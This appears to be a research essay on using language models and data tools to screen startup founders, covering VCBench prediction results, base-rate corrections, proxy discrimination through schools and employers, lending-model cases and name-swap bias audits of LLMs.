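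A language model may recognise a famous founder and recall what happened instead of making a prediction. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 named a founder from a file without names after less than two minutes of web searching. Chen and colleagues removed names, companies, places and dates, and replaced exact job lengths with ranges of years and university names with world rankings. They then told two models to identify 300 of the successful founders. The identification rate fell from 77.0% on the original files to 15.1% on the final ones with web search, and from 17.2% to 1.3% without it. They also deleted founders whom the models had identified at least twice, which probably removed some of the most distinctive successes.

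Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and o3 on the older files, which hid only the founder's name. GPT-4o's precision was 45.8% on those files and 29.1% on the anonymised ones, while o3's recall was 20.6% on the older files and 7.0% on the anonymised ones. The older files held more detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the difference arose because the models recognised the founders. A vendor that tests its product on named founders from past years may therefore report an accuracy that it can't repeat with new founders.

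The table shows the results for all nine models. Chen and colleagues gave each model the profiles and asked for a prediction, without training it on founders' outcomes. The last column, which is not from VCBench, converts each precision to the real market's 1.9% base rate using the calculation in the next subsection.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Precision at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
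| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 0.221 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 0.212 | 7.6% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 0.201 | 3.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 0.194 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 | 18.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 0.151 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 | 22.1% |

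The models differ mostly in how readily they select founders. DeepSeek-V3 selected very few and was often right, but it found only about 24 of the successes, a recall of 3.0%. Chen and colleagues divided the data into six equal parts, and in one of them DeepSeek-V3 selected no one. Gemini-2.5-Flash found more than two-thirds of the successes by selecting nearly half of all founders. A fund that wants a short list for its partners would choose a different model from a fund that wants to avoid missing successful founders.

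Later models have superseded all nine, so these scores show what general-purpose models could do in 2025. By April 2026 the leaders on VCBench were systems built for the task. Ihlamur lists Verifiable-RL at 0.366, Policy Induction at 0.340 and Random Rule Forest at 0.281. VCBench shares several authors with the last two, which gives those systems an advantage. The organisers keep half the profiles private for scoring, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

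A model can learn from these profiles that founders with earlier exits succeed more often. In Ihlamur's training data, founders who had already taken one company to an exit succeeded 22.8% of the time and those with two exits 60.0%, compared with 8.5% for everyone else. A rule that picks anyone with an earlier exit scored 0.289 on 900 profiles that Ihlamur had held back. That is higher than GPT-4o's average, although the two scores come from different profiles.

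However, 84% of the successful founders in that held-back set had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur found almost nothing in their careers that set them apart from founders who failed. On the private half of VCBench, the full model picked 73 of the 405 successes and 151 failures. Such a model would mostly help founders who have already succeeded, and few of them are likely to be women, because women are rare among repeat founders.

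On the same benchmark, Policy Induction and Verifiable-RL both scored above the F0.5 of about 0.30 that Ihlamur concludes is the limit for any method using career data. The limit probably comes from Ihlamur's 28 features, not from the careers themselves. Newer general-purpose models do not always predict better. When Ihlamur and colleagues gave three Gemini models the PHBench launch figures without names or descriptions, all three ranked the launches worse than a basic statistical model did, and the most capable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came last.

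### From the benchmark to the real market

The success rate in VCBench is almost five times that of the real market, which makes every model look more precise than it would be in use. GPT-4o's result can be adjusted for this difference.

On VCBench, where 9% of founders succeed, GPT-4o picks 16.2% of the successful founders with 29.1% precision. This implies that it also picks about 3.9% of the founders who fail. Among 100,000 founders, 9,000 would succeed, and GPT-4o would pick 1,458 of them. At 29.1% precision, it would make about 5,010 picks in total, so about 3,552 would be among the 91,000 founders who fail.

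In a pool of 100,000 founders at the real 1.9% base rate, 1,900 would succeed, and GPT-4o would find 308 of them. It would also wrongly pick 3.9% of the 98,100 failures, or about 3,830. Its precision would be 308 out of 4,138, or 7.4%, so about 13 of every 14 founders it recommended would not reach the $500 million mark.

Chen and colleagues put the precision of top-tier venture firms at 5.6% and that of Y Combinator at 3.2%. They report that GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the base rate, compared with 2.9 times for top-tier firms, but warn that these multiples may not hold at the real base rate. After the correction, GPT-4o's multiple rises to 3.9, so its lead over the investors grows even though its precision falls.

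Skipping the correction can cause large errors. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a model with 25.1% precision on VCBench as roughly 13 times better than the average real-world venture fund. That figure comes from dividing a precision measured at a 9% base rate by one measured at 1.9%. The calculation used for GPT-4o gives this model a precision of 6.2%, or about three times the average.

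The correction assumes that GPT-4o would find the same share of successes and wrongly pick the same share of failures in the real market as in VCBench. The second assumption is doubtful because VCBench leaves out companies that count as neither successes nor failures under its definitions, such as one that sold for $100 million. Many of these are respectable companies whose founders probably look much like successful founders. This group can be large. In *From Ideas to Actions* (2026), which sorts 37,569 startups, most of them in AI, 4% clearly succeeded, 43% clearly failed and 53% were ambiguous. If GPT-4o wrongly picked 5.3% of the non-successes in the real market instead of 3.9%, its precision would fall to 5.6% and it would lose its lead over top-tier firms.

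The investors' side of the comparison is also imprecise. Founders choose which investors to approach, and popular founders choose whose money to take, so a top-tier firm sees better candidates than the average startup but cannot always invest in the ones it wants. Investors also help their companies afterwards. Backing from a well-known firm makes it easier to raise more money, and raising more than $500 million counts as success in VCBench. GPT-4o only has to pick founders from their files. In a market of 45,000 startups, the size that Chen and colleagues estimate for 2010 to 2018, it would pick about 1,860, far more than any one fund could back.

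It is also unclear how much of the investors' record reflects skill. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with 1,000 sets of random portfolios, in which each company was replaced by a random one that had raised money in the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely to achieve very high returns than the random ones, and slightly less likely to contain only failures. Even the best investors did no better than the luckiest of 8,249 random pickers would have done. This weakens the case that the large gaps between investors, such as those Jackson and Strebulaev found, reflect skill.

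However, all of the randomly chosen companies had already convinced an investor. The study therefore shows that investors hardly beat one another, but not whether they beat a random choice among all applicants, as the Chicago fund did. Knicker and colleagues also had no data on returns, so they used growth in the size of funding rounds instead.

A fairer comparison would give people and an algorithm the same companies to judge, as André Retterath's 2020 study did with 111 investment professionals. Crumling (2024) cites the study in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* as evidence that an algorithm can outperform actual investments. Such a test removes differences in deal flow, but it also removes meetings and reference calls, where investors may learn the most.

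### What changed when firms adopted data tools

All of these tests use past data. Two economists have instead studied venture firms before and after they adopted data tools, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, finds that firms using such tools invest more in startups that resemble earlier ones and get better at avoiding failures among them, but become less likely to back the rare major successes, defined as stock-market listings and highly cited patents. In an interview for HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli says the study measures resemblance by comparing the text of a startup's business description with those of previously funded startups in the same industry. Bonelli attributes the results to past data, which contain a lot of information about familiar kinds of business and very little about new ones.

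Firms that adopt data tools may differ from others in many ways, so Bonelli looked for an outside event that pushed some of them to adopt. Amazon's cloud service made it much cheaper to start software and web companies, which gave investors in those industries more startups to sort through and more reason to automate. The method works only if cheap cloud computing affected investors' choices through automation alone. This is a strong assumption, because cloud computing also changed the kinds of startups they could choose from.

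Crumling studied 927 US venture firms between 2010 and 2022 and treated a firm as data-driven from the year it hired its first data scientist. After that hire, firms made 15% more investments a year outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states where most venture money goes. In areas with very little venture activity, the increase was 60%. These increases are small in absolute terms, at about half an investment and 0.15 investments per firm per year. Firms that hired a new venture partner instead also invested more, but only in the three main states, so growth alone does not seem to explain the result.

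Crumling has since revised the study and, in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data Driven Venture Capitalists*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, puts the increase in investments outside a firm's usual places and industries at about 20% a year. Data-driven firms were especially likely to add first-time founders and founders who had not attended elite universities. Investments outside a firm's usual areas were no more likely than those within them to raise an early follow-on round, but among companies that got through the early rounds, they were more likely to achieve a large exit.

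Both findings can be true because the studies measure different kinds of novelty. Crumling looks at who and where the founder is, and Bonelli at how new the business idea is. For example, a fund's software might find a first-time founder in Ohio, far from the fund's network, who is building payroll software much like that of five companies investors have already backed. Crumling would count this as reaching beyond the network, and Bonelli would count it as favouring familiar ideas.

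The findings on major successes are also compatible. In a hypothetical example, a firm makes 80 investments inside its network, five of which become major successes, and 20 outside it, one of which does. After buying data tools, it makes 76 inside, with three major successes, and 24 outside, with two. Its success rate outside the network rises from 5% to 8%, consistent with Crumling's results, while its total number of major successes falls from six to five, consistent with Bonelli's. Nobody has yet tested both effects on the same set of firms.

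Some screening software searches company registers and websites, adding founders whom the firm would never otherwise have met. Other software then scores them and removes those who don't resemble past successes. Duarte benefited from the search but was hurt by the scoring. A firm can therefore look at more first-time founders than before and still pass over those with the most unusual companies.

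Bissoto argues that the loss of major successes comes from how investors use the technology, not from the technology itself. An algorithm Bissoto trained on past listings put 55% more money into startups that later listed than an investor choosing at random would have, and about half as much into failures. So a model can target large outcomes if its developers train it to predict listings. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the startups that listed had all raised venture money already.

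Bissoto's evidence from real investors is more limited. After Google, Facebook and Microsoft released their machine-learning software in 2015 and 2016, they or their parent companies took part in 6.25% of the funding rounds of startups that later went public, up from 1.2%. Better algorithms could explain the increase, but so could the companies' growing wealth and their appeal to founders.

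## How school prestige and past employers act as proxies

A screening model can favour men without receiving data on founders' sex. If most of the recorded successes belong to men, the model will treat facts that are more common among men as signs of success. Schools and past employers matter most, because almost every founder's profile lists them and because admissions offices and recruiters have already chosen who can list the famous ones.

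Amazon ran into this problem with job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on the accounts of five unnamed people who knew the project. Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

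Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the particular terms they had found, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of bias and because the models recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon says its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations.

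The case applies well to any model that reads whole founder profiles, because those profiles contain the same sort of colleges, clubs and verbs as résumés. It applies less well to a score built from a few chosen features, such as a school's rank, because the word "women's" is not an input to such a score.

### Why deleting race and sex is not enough

Computer scientists call removing protected traits from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because other features carry the same information. Sometimes a single feature is enough, such as a first name, and sometimes it takes a combination, such as a browsing history. A founder's college, first employer and hobbies may each reveal little about the founder's sex but together reveal a good deal.

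Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse: a feature's capacity, which is how accurately someone could infer the protected trait from it, and its use, which is whether it changes the model's output. Almost every feature has some capacity, and Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse nearly any feature of being a proxy. A model that receives a founder's postcode but ignores it is not discriminating by postcode.

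Tschantz finds no agreed meaning of proxy discrimination. Some writers count any use of a feature that can stand in for membership of a protected group. Others count it only if the model uses the feature for that reason. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the term originally covered only deliberate discrimination in the United States, in which someone chose a proxy because of its link to a group. A learning algorithm has no such motive, so the dispute is now about what the feature contributes to the prediction.

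Capacity can at least be put into numbers. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the online lending company Upstart, starts from a rule of probability:

odds of belonging to the group, given the feature = (how many times more common the feature is inside the group than outside it) × (odds before seeing the feature)

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 30% of group A and 10% of group B hold an elite degree. The degree is three times as common in A, so a founder who has one has a 75% chance of belonging to A. A rule that flags a feature only when it reveals the group with 95% certainty would not flag the degree. Such a rule protects small groups least, because the smaller the group, the more concentrated in it a feature must be before the rule flags it. With equal groups, the feature must be 19 times as common in one group as in the other. For a group that makes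 up 3% of the pool, it must be about 614 times as common, and for a group at 1%, roughly the share of Black founders among the venture-backed, 1,881 times.

Sharma proposes requiring the same multiple for every group and checking a feature's most revealing value instead of its average. The second proposal suits schools because a founder's college usually reveals little about the founder's sex, but a women's college reveals it almost completely.

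### Three reasons an elite degree can predict success

Whether a fund should use the degree depends on why the degree predicts success, so capacity does not settle the question. The table shows three possibilities, using invented success rates for groups A and B.

| Why the degree predicts success | Group A, with and without it | Group B, with and without it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries the same information in both groups | 6% and 3% | 6% and 3% | Graduates do better within each group |
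| It only stands in for the group | 6% and 6% | 3% and 3% | The graduates' advantage vanishes within each group |
| It carries information, but the model gives it too much weight | 6% and 3%, though the model predicts 9% and 3% | 6% and 3%, though the model predicts 9% and 3% | At the same score, graduates succeed less often than others |

A proxy can look like a real signal when data from different groups are pooled. Suppose 6% of founders in group A succeed and 3% in group B, and a prestigious degree makes no difference to anyone's chances. Take 1,000 founders from each group, with 300 graduates of prestigious schools in A and 100 in B. Across both groups, 21 of the 400 graduates succeed (5.3%), compared with 69 of the 1,600 others (4.3%). A model without group data will therefore score graduates higher. This could easily happen if success is measured by later funding and investors fund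 A more readily. US fair-lending lawyers call such a feature a close proxy. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes it as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait.

To test whether a feature is a close proxy, a developer trains the model on one group at a time, with the feature and without it. If the feature improves the predictions in neither group, it was only a stand-in for group membership. Sharma objects that the answer depends on what the model predicts, so one feature can be a proxy in one model and harmless in another. A fund screening founders could use that dependence by running the test once with later funding as the label and once with revenue. If a founder's school improved only the funding predictions, the fund would learn more from it about investors than about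 founders.

A model that overweights an elite degree still passes the one-group test, because the degree does predict success. But it can rank founders in the wrong order. For example, a founder without the degree who is correctly scored at an 8% chance of success because she has paying customers would rank below a graduate who is scored at 9% but has a true chance of 6%. A developer can find the error by comparing how often graduates and other founders with equal scores went on to succeed. Lyonnet and Stern ran a version of this check on human investors and found that French funds overweight elite schools about threefold.

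Some claims of overweighting rest on a weaker comparison. IMD's *The cost of venture capitalism's inherent gender (and other) biases* (2026) reports that, among 22,345 startups, each step up in a founder's education is associated with about 21.7% more funding. The founders of the 165 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) mostly hold undergraduate degrees, so IMD concludes that investors over-reward education. But if most founders of every kind stopped at an undergraduate degree, so would most unicorn founders, even if a doctorate helped. Testing the claim requires comparing the share of founders at each education level who succeeded.

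All of these tests need data on founders' groups, which funds rarely have. US lenders often don't know their borrowers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma shows that such estimates make a proxy look weaker than it is. Successes are also scarce. Even if the degree were worthless and the true success rate were 3%, six or more of 100 graduates from group B would succeed by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing founders with equal scores also can't reveal bias in the success label itself.

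### A fair score and an unequal screen

Now suppose the degree carries the same information in both groups, as in the table's top row, and the fund weights it correctly. The fund has time to read only 400 files, so it admits only graduates of elite schools.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pass the screen | 300 | 100 |
| Successes among those who pass (6%) | 18 | 6 |
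| Successes among those rejected (3%) | 21 | 27 |
| Share of the group's successes found | 46% | 18% |

The screen selects 30% of founders in group A and 10% in group B, an impact ratio of 0.33. It treats founders with the same degree identically, and its precision is 6% in both groups. Its recall is higher for group A, where it finds 18 of 39 future successes, than for group B, where it finds six of 33.

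Overall, 3.9% of founders in A and 3.3% in B succeed, so a founder from B is about 85% as likely as one from A to succeed, but only a third as likely to get a reading. The cut-off causes the larger gap in readings by turning a modest difference in odds into a yes or a no. Most of B's successes come from founders without the degree, because 90% of its founders lack one.

Requiring a second credential can lower the impact ratio further. Suppose the fund also requires a past job at a well-known technology company, which 30% of A and 10% of B have had. If the job and the degree were unrelated, 9% of A and 1% of B would pass, and the ratio would fall to 0.11. But famous employers recruit at famous schools, so many people have both credentials, and the ratio would usually be between 0.11 and 0.33.

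### Schools and employers in founder scores

VCBench, the anonymised test of founder prediction, still keeps this kind of signal. Chen and colleagues replace each university's name with its exact position in the QS world rankings to preserve "educational prestige". The sample profile lists a history degree from an institution with "QS rank 42".

VCBench also tested whether including a school's exact rank made founders easier to identify, and found that it made them harder to identify. A model with web search identified 18.3% of the successful founders in the sample without ranks, 15.4% with ranks in broad bands, and 12.7% with exact ranks, apparently because looking up current rankings led to the wrong school. The exact rank is therefore a good choice for privacy. However, the profiles have no field for race or sex, so a developer who tunes a model on all 4,500 public profiles cannot learn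 from them whether the rank improves predictions equally for each group.

For employers, by contrast, the profiles currently give size and industry but not name or standing. Chen and colleagues would like to add a marker of prestige, such as Fortune 500 membership. They acknowledge that their sources cover publicly visible technology founders best and often miss under-represented groups. A prestige marker would make the profiles more informative about the careers that the data already cover well.

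Commercial scores have used schools and past employers for years. In September 2021 the data company CB Insights launched Management Mosaic, which rated a startup's team out of 1,000. According to CB Insights (2021), the score used past employers, when the person joined them, what milestones those companies reached in that time, schools, degrees, and "network quality", meaning the people a founder is likely to know. The company's data scientists derived the score from thousands of successful technology companies and their teams. If they studied only successes, they could not tell whether these credentials predict success, because founders who failed may have had the same ones.

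The employer signals favour a narrow kind of career. Ines Duarte, the hypothetical pharmacist, worked for a hospital, and hospitals seldom reach the milestones that such a score rewards. Tech Brew's *An AI tool meant to reduce bias in investing could exacerbate it* reports that the score preferred people who joined a successful company early, so Uber's 50th product manager would count for more than its 500th. Early employees of the technology giants were mostly white or Asian men. A model that rewards early employees repeats the hiring decisions those few companies made when they were young, whatever the reasons for those decisions.

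Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, told Tech Brew that CB Insights' claim to reduce bias was "extremely naive", and that four of the company's six published signals were proxies for protected traits. Anand Sanwal, then its chief executive, replied that the training data left out race and gender, that there was "no evidence to suggest bias in the results", and that the model would change as founding teams changed. CB Insights confirmed that it had commissioned no audit or outside review.

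Neither side had enough evidence to settle whether the score discriminates. A score can discriminate without using race or gender, and a lack of evidence means little when nobody has looked for it. But the critics showed only that the score could discriminate, not that it did. Tech Brew notes, for example, that the score gave credit to chief technical officers with an MBA and that 8% of MBA graduates are Black. That share is eight times the Black share of venture-backed founders, so the figure alone cannot show whether the signal helped or hurt Black founders. Díaz Thomas's law-review article, *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Venture Capital* (2022), concludes that the score automates discrimination, but it takes its facts about the tool from press reports and does not test the claim.

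The founder rating has since become a small part of CB Insights' overall Mosaic score, in which management strength now has a 5% weight, against 50% for growth and 40% for financial strength. Management strength therefore adds at most 50 points out of 1,000, which could matter to a company near a cut-off, such as the 608 points that marked the top tenth in October 2023. It can count for up to 10% when other data are missing, which is most likely to affect young companies. CB Insights' current product page, *Mosaic Score*, still bases management strength on "experience, network, and education".

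School prestige can also affect the financial part of the score, which includes funding history. If investors give too much weight to elite schools, graduates of those schools raise money more easily and score higher, even if the formula excludes education. CB Insights says it ranks companies against their peers and does not simply reward the amount raised. That accounts for size, but not for some founders finding it easier to raise money. The company reports that its top tenth contained 80% of the startups that became unicorns within two years, but it gives no results by founders' race or sex.

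### Upstart and its monitor

The longest public debate about judging applicants by their school has been in lending. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, used Upstart's online rate tool to price loans for fictional borrowers who differed only in their college. According to its *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), a graduate of Howard University, where 89% of students are Black, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University in Las Cruces, where about 59% of students are Latino, would pay at least $1,724 more.

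The group called this "educational redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods. Its director, Seth Frotman, said borrowers could "pay a penalty because of who they sit next to in the classroom". Upstart disputed the findings. A comparison of three colleges shows that the school changed the price of a loan, but it cannot show how the model treated Black borrowers in general or whether the school predicted repayment.

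Upstart then let outsiders test its model, which no founder-scoring company is known to have done. In December 2020 it agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group were equal, on average, to the rest. Howard meets that threshold, but New Mexico State does not.

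The monitor, Relman Colfax, first tested how well Upstart's data could predict a borrower's race, as described in its second report, from 2021. Guessing from each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434 on F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Two models with access to all of Upstart's variables scored 0.495 and 0.480, which the monitor considered no meaningful gain. The monitor had planned to then retrain Upstart's model separately on white and non-white applicants, with and without any suspicious variables, but it skipped this step because no variable stood out.

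In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor found no evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. It warned that a complex model can combine harmless variables internally into a proxy, and that its own method could not detect this. Upstart, quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". The parties never agreed on how to judge whether a model with smaller disparities was accurate enough to replace the existing one.

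As in the worked example, there is a gap even though no feature is a close proxy. The monitor's test results are consistent with the features working equally well in every group, but they don't prove it, because the one-group test was never run. A lender is in a better position than a fund to run that test, because it learns within a few years which of its many thousands of borrowers repaid.

### Earnest and the school-level default rate

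In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims over its lending models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The disputed variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a government measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it in its score for refinancing student loans until September 2017.

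The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, alleges that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. People at Earnest chose the variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, and the company allegedly never tested the model for disparate impact. Earnest denies breaking the law, and no court ruled on the claims because the company settled. It agreed to stop using the variable and to test its models every year.

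The default rate and the QS rank both describe an institution, but the model applies them to everyone who went there. A careful borrower from a college with a high default rate is penalized for other students' defaults, and a strong founder from an unranked university starts at a disadvantage to a weak one from a famous school. These measures may still be the best information available on a stranger, but they become less useful once the lender or fund knows more about the person.

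The Massachusetts case also gives reason to doubt that people do better than models. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override the model. They worked from a five-page list of factors with no policy for balancing them, and an applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score did not support. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. The Attorney General's Office objected to this discretion as well as to the model, and alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to copy its staff's decisions.

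### The case for using credentials

Credentials carry information, and elite-school graduates succeeded more often in Lyonnet and Stern's data. Deleting every feature that correlates with a group would discard that information. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, cited in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), argue that withholding these variables often removes criteria that are justifiably relevant to the decision.

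In the worked example, suppose the fund stops using the degree and reads 400 files at random, 200 from each group. The impact ratio rises to 1, and twice as many founders from group B have their files read. But the fund now finds about 14 future successes instead of 24. Group A's count falls from 18 to about eight, while group B's rises only from six to between six and seven. Group B's strong founders would benefit from a signal that identifies the 27 successes among the group's 900 founders without the degree, such as early customers, but a fund has to look for that signal.

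Removing one proxy can also increase the influence of another. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of an employer whose model uses both a candidate's degree, which correlates with sex, and zip code, which correlates with race. Adjusting the model to reduce the link between degree and sex may make it rely more on zip code. Similarly, if a fund deletes school names, its model could rely more on past employers or on who introduced the founder.

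Sanwal's best argument was that investors without a score rely on introductions and their own contacts, which he called "a biased sample of available information". Earnest's overrides support his argument, and so does Crumling's finding that venture firms which hired data scientists were more likely to add founders from outside elite universities. A written weight also has an advantage over a partner's instinct because someone can read, test and change it, but that advantage is theoretical as long as vendors keep the weights private and publish no results by group.

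The defence is weaker for founders than for borrowers. Credit data predict repayment fairly well, but in Ihlamur's study, career data barely predicted success for founders without an earlier exit. If schools and employers add so little for these founders, a fund loses little accuracy by ignoring them and can hardly justify the unequal selection rates that come with using them. It might still give the profiles to a language model, which can favour famous names because of its training.

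## Language models as readers of profiles and pitches

A fund can use a language model to screen founders even if the fund has no records of past founders. It writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and adds a founder's profile or pitch deck. The model returns a score and a few paragraphs of reasons.

*SSFF* (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024) includes the prompts for a research system that imitates a team of venture analysts. One prompt sorts founders into five levels. Level 5 is for people who have taken a company public, sold one for more than $500 million or built one with over $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Level 3 is for people who start their first company after 10 to 15 years in technical and management jobs. According to the prompt, they often have advanced degrees or a background at "top-tier institutions". Another prompt is used to produce a competency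 score, and its sample founder has a Stanford MBA and five years at Google. A final prompt combines the market, product and founder reports into a decision to "Invest" or "Hold", with a rationale.

The written criteria for the levels put recent graduates, dropouts and people "largely disconnected from tech circles" in Level 1. Ines Duarte, the invented hospital pharmacist, could be placed there despite her experience. The system also gives the model the success rate of founders at each level, including 24% at Level 1 and 92% at Level 5. But Wang and colleagues calculated those rates on a sample in which half the founders had succeeded. In a market where 1.9% succeed, the same data would give Level 5 founders a success rate of about 18%.

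In a model trained on outcomes, such as Ihlamur's 227 decision trees, a reader can look up how much an earlier exit adds to the score. A language model has no such entry for Stanford, Google or a founder's first name. Its response to those words comes from its training text and from later training, often called alignment, that steers its answers towards what people approve of. The SSFF prompts identify education as important but don't specify its weight. Nobody at the fund chose that weight or can look it up, so the practical way to estimate it is to change a word such as "Stanford" and see whether the score changes.

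### Swapping a name

In a swap audit, the auditor gives a model copies of a document that differ in one attribute, usually the name, and compares the results. Gornall and Strebulaev used the same idea when they emailed identical pitches to investors under different names. The method works better on software, which can assess the same document thousands of times without earlier copies affecting later results.

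Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on 14 models. They made 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and asked each model for a yes or no to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the white-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The measure is the difference in selection rates:

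(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

Pairs with matching answers don't affect the comparison. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split roughly in half, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. Audits that use scores instead report the average difference in points.

A swap audit measures only the effect of the swapped attribute. A model that treats names identically can still favour men through proxy variables such as past employers.

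### What the résumé audits found

Most of the evidence comes from studies of hiring. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés on a scale of 0 to 100. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, then swapped the names and asked again. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them out of 10 under 12 pairs of male and female names.

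Two audits also examined pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 résumés to seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version.

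| Audit | Models | Men and women | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Women score 0.45 points higher out of 100 | Compared with white men, Black men score 0.30 points lower and Black women 0.38 higher |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Men pass 1.92 points more often | White names pass 2.12 points more often |
| Gao and colleagues | Models from 2024 to 2026 | Women pass up to 5.80 points more often, or no gap | Black names pass up to 3.01 points more often, or no gap |
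| Rozado | 22 models | Models prefer women | Not tested |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five models | Women score 0.16 points higher out of 10 | Not tested |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven older models | Women are 14% more likely to be hired, but most models offer them less pay | Not tested |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models | Salary estimates are 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men | Varies by model |

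Recent models mostly favour women when choosing whom to interview or scoring candidates. This was true even in Japan, where few women are in management, although one of the five models tested there, Llama 3.3, showed no significant preference by itself. On questions about money, models tend to favour men. Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in the same models, although the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar across all industries. Human investors similarly reply slightly more often to cold emails from women but give them less money. A fund that asks a model to suggest the size of an investment should therefore test that answer separately from the score.

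The results on race are less settled. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. But Keita and colleagues review work by Haozhe An and colleagues (not the team in the table) in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

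Most of these gaps are small, but a strict cut-off enlarges their effect. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and women score 0.16 points higher, as in the Japanese audit. A cut-off that passes 35% of men then passes 41% of women, an impact ratio of 0.85. A cut-off that passes 5% of men passes 6.9% of women, which lowers the ratio to 0.72. The interviewee in the Oxford study estimated that 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's attention, which is close to the stricter cut-off.

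### Why the audits disagree

The two GPT-3.5 results in the table go in opposite directions on sex, so differences between models can't explain all the disagreement between the studies. An and colleagues asked for a score on a full résumé, while Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer about a short profile and a job posting.

The way a model is asked to judge applicants can even reverse its bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models distribute money among 600 invented appeals for financial help, a task that resembles investing more than hiring does. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. A fund chooses between the same two methods when it decides whether to score each founder against a threshold or have the model rank the week's applicants.

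*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that assertive or communal vocabulary in a job advert in the prompt changes how models treat men and women. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates over white ones, while wording about cultural fit had the opposite effect. The experiments covered only recruitment, but a fund's description of its ideal founder could have similar effects.

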